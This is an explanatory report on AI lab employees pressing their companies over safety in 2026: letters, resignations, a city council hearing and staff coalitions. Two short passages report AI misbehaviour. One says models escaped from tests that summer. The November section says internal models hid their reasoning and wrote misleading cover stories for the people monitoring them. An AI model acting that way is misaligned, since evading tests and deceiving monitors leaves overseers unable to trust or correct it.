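*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July, was about AI development in general. It had more than 1,100 signatories, including employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

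According to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*, the signatories argued that industry, government and society might need the option to take more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They warned that competition put companies under strong pressure not to slow down alone.

Google's staff addressed their 2018 letter on Project Maven to their chief executive, while some of the most powerful people in the industry signed this one, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, but did not ask any company to do so immediately. Because Amodei had signed the letter, an employee could hardly use it to demand an answer from him, though she could quote it to him if he later opposed a way of slowing down.

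The number of signatures is weak evidence of what most staff think. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. Even if all of the first 1,100 signatories had worked there, they would have been only about a fifth of its workforce.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. He had moved partly because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*

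Coxon told his bosses at Anthropic about his concerns before he left, and he considered moving to a safety job there. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Mint doesn't report what his bosses said to him.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish article, reproduces his posts at length. He made several separate claims:

- OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives".
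- People who build AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many executives and senior researchers chose careful words for the press but admitted their fear in private.
- Many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the danger. People at Anthropic understood it, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.
- A private company should not be starting such a gamble from its own Slack.
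- US companies could now more easily agree to pace their work, but preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

He also asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

The claim about private fears is about leaders' honesty, and Coxon had worked at both companies. Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly gave him some support. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company's intentions were good but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Several other colleagues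 still at the company endorsed Coxon's concerns.

Hubinger's statement is good evidence that Anthropic had no finished plan, because he leads that work and could have lost his job for saying so. It doesn't show that executives were hiding their fears, though they may have softened their language. Altman had warned in a 2023 blog post that AI could do "grievous harm to the world", and Amodei had published his concerns many times.

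Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. He told Axios that he had not personally seen it compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he worried that pressure to move fast could lead teams to skip steps in future. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy was therefore little use to him. California's SB 53 would probably not have given him monthly updates either, since he objected to the company's strategy and the industry's general direction.

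He left Anthropic after four months and gave up all his stock in the company, because employees must stay six months before any of it vests. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he could lose money if the industry took his advice and slowed down.

*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, defended the company's intentions, but in a personal post.

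#### Questions from a city council

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By the end of the week, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The council was considering a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. Coxon thought the switch might help for a while, but he wanted companies to develop the most advanced models more slowly.

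OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered "I don't know" and added that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as a 20% one. Asked about the dismissed researchers, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether OpenAI had fired them for sharing information. But she said the company had "strong internal policies that protect against retaliation".

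Menin could make companies appear in public, which no employee can do. But she did not learn much more than an employee would have, because OpenAI's witness had not taken part in the decision. She would have learned more from someone who had read the investigators' file.

One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations. That might encourage an engineer who finds a falsified test to report it. Coxon would probably have received nothing, since he had no violation to report.

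### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

After Coxon's resignation, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, who described similar discussions in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six people said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

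Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The coalition, which had begun as an informal side project, sought tougher protections and a way for workers to act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told people considering leaving that they could also ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

This is closer to a union's approach than to Coxon's. A group of employees who stay can compare what a company promised with what their teams received, and can keep asking. In 2024 the Superalignment researchers knew that OpenAI was refusing their requests for computing power, but other teams may not have known. A coalition could have connected the teams. But it would not have a recognised union's legal right to information, and members at different companies would have to avoid sharing trade secrets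 with competitors.

In February, several people responsible for building safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within a week, according to Barrett (2026) in *AI safety shake-up*. An Anthropic safety researcher left that year to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril, according to Reporter.gr, citing the Wall Street Journal. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentioned a former OpenAI safety employee who called the company's safety culture inherently broken. The former employee wanted Silicon Valley to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, who design systems so that no single failure can cause a disaster.

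### Did employees change their leaders' minds?

Four decisions in the autumn of 2026 went roughly the way outspoken employees wanted, but each has another plausible explanation.

| Decision | Sign of staff influence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Altman said OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals | He said it at a staff meeting in the week Coxon resigned | The Hugging Face breach; OpenAI had already paused some tests |
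| Amodei called for slower progress | His essay came out four days after Coxon's resignation | He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July |
| Greg Brockman cancelled a $25 million political donation | Some researchers had openly criticised the group that would have received it | A growing political backlash against AI |
| OpenAI backed state AI bills | Researchers and other employees say they pushed for this | OpenAI credits its models' progress; companies also want to shape rules they expect anyway |

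At the staff meeting, Altman said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. This gave the employees who wanted a pause an answer directly from the chief executive, but he made OpenAI's slowdown depend on its rivals. If OpenAI carried on at full speed, he could truthfully say that the others had not agreed to stop, and staff would struggle to show that he had broken his word.

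On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments, and unilaterally committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with him.

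Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay, but he can't have given Amodei the idea, since Amodei had signed a letter on the same subject in July. Safety incidents also seem to have influenced the companies more than anyone's arguments did. After their models escaped from tests that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some evaluations to add monitoring and safeguards. When employees asked for a pause in September, Altman offered one that depended on other companies.

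Both companies had commercial reasons to hesitate. They planned to go public within a year, and Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models. Two people told the New York Times that the companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together. An employee could test how serious that fear was by asking whether the company had asked the competition authorities for advice, and what the authorities had said.

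Influence is easier to believe in Brockman's case. He had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had publicly criticised, and he could drop the donation without delaying a model or losing a customer. However, Curi doesn't quote his reasons, and a group that favoured light regulation may also have become an embarrassment as politicians turned against AI.

OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and employees told Curi they had helped to move the company away from opposing regulation and pro-regulation candidates. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company but said its positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology".

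The spokesperson's explanation and the employees' could both be true, because researchers see what the technology can do and may have shown executives alarming results while arguing for an audit law. OpenAI had a reason to play down staff pressure, since admitting to it would have invited more, and employees had a reason to exaggerate their success.

### The warnings of November

Employees' public statements in September had mostly been about where AI was heading. On 24 November, Mills reported fears about existing models. Her sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix such problems, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

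Her report suggests that staff at the companies had moved on to debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use and never release them. An Anthropic spokesperson said this would not be enough, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

That answer makes it more important that employees can question leadership. Customers and outside researchers can find some of the faults in a model that a company releases, but if the company only uses the model itself, almost everyone who could notice a problem works there or has a contract with it.

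According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, and Senator Brian Schatz said delaying action until the following year was indefensible. IBTimes UK noted that the Axios article included no response from executives to the specific allegation that they would put profit first.

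### Researchers whom companies cannot replace

Top AI researchers have unusual power over their employers because there are so few of them. In 2025, competition pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some also have favourable vesting schedules, so they can leave sooner without losing shares, and many are free to criticise their industry on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

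Most employees don't have that protection. Suppose three people at one company sign a letter asking it to delay a model. The first designs training methods and has offers from two competitors. The second is a first-year engineer whose shares have not vested. The third reviews the model's answers through an agency, on a contract that ends on 31 December.

Even if the company resents the letter, it has to be careful with the first signatory, because losing her could set its work back by months. It could replace the engineer fairly quickly. It could get rid of the contractor simply by letting his contract run out, and he would struggle to show that the letter was the reason. He may also know more than the other two about how the model behaves with vulnerable users.

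Employees in the United States on H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, could also lose their immigration status if they lose their jobs. They generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A highly skilled researcher would probably find a sponsor in time, but she might not want to risk having to take her children out of school.

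Coxon is a partial exception. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his departure can't have damaged its work much. His influence came from his large audience and from senior colleagues who agreed with him. Few people who resign get either. He could also afford to give up his unvested stock.

Researchers may also lose some of their power if AI takes over more of their work. A company that can train its next model with half as many scientists has less reason to fear losing one. Staff who want a permanent right to ask questions would do better to secure it while they are still hard to replace.

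### Whether staff should have more influence

Wiblin wants more employees to object loudly and, in some cases, to resign and speak out. He argues that AI is moving too quickly for people to wait for governments, and that modest efforts to hold companies to account have achieved a surprising amount. He also thinks pressure works partly because many people in these companies want to do the right thing.

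Wiblin cites as an example a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in the autumn. By his account, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to stop a dangerous training run, any order would have lapsed after 45 days, and states would have lost the power to require companies to publish their safety plans or report incidents. After a public outcry, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state law. Wiblin thinks the proposed changes are too small and has urged Anthropic's staff to say so.

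Anthropic was lobbying for a nationwide law, and doing so in private made it hard for even its own employees to object. A company that wants staff to trust its safety promises could at least show them the laws it is asking for. Employees could then check whether Anthropic's lobbying matched Amodei's public statements.

The main objection to staff pressure is that researchers are accountable to nobody. Curi writes that any deal the companies strike with the administration, or with each other, will also have to satisfy their top scientists. Policymakers complained to her that the companies alternately opposed and supported regulation. One source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

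One objection to staff pressure is that voters did not choose the researchers, though they did not choose Altman or Amodei either. The objection is weakest when staff ask for public oversight, as with the California audit bill, because legislators still make the decision. It is stronger when a few scientists can quietly veto an agreement with an elected government. Even then, a company is normally free not to sell to the Pentagon, and its employees are free to quit. The public just needs to know who made the decision and why.

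Employees' shares create another difficulty. Staff at the leading companies might favour a coordinated slowdown partly because it would make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up, but perhaps more often their shares give them a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's stock fell below its listing price in premarket trading on the day Mills's report appeared. IBTimes UK doesn't link the two events, and the fall may have had other causes, but any employee with stock who spoke to Mills risked losing money. Organisers of future letters could ask signatories to declare whether they own shares in an AI company, without saying how many.

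Employees also know much more about some subjects than others. An engineer who says that nobody monitored a test can usually point to logs, and executives should be able to answer her. Hubinger's 10%, however, is a personal estimate, and other well-informed people would give very different numbers. Knowing how worried the experts are can help legislators, but no chief executive could use company records to settle whether the estimate is right.
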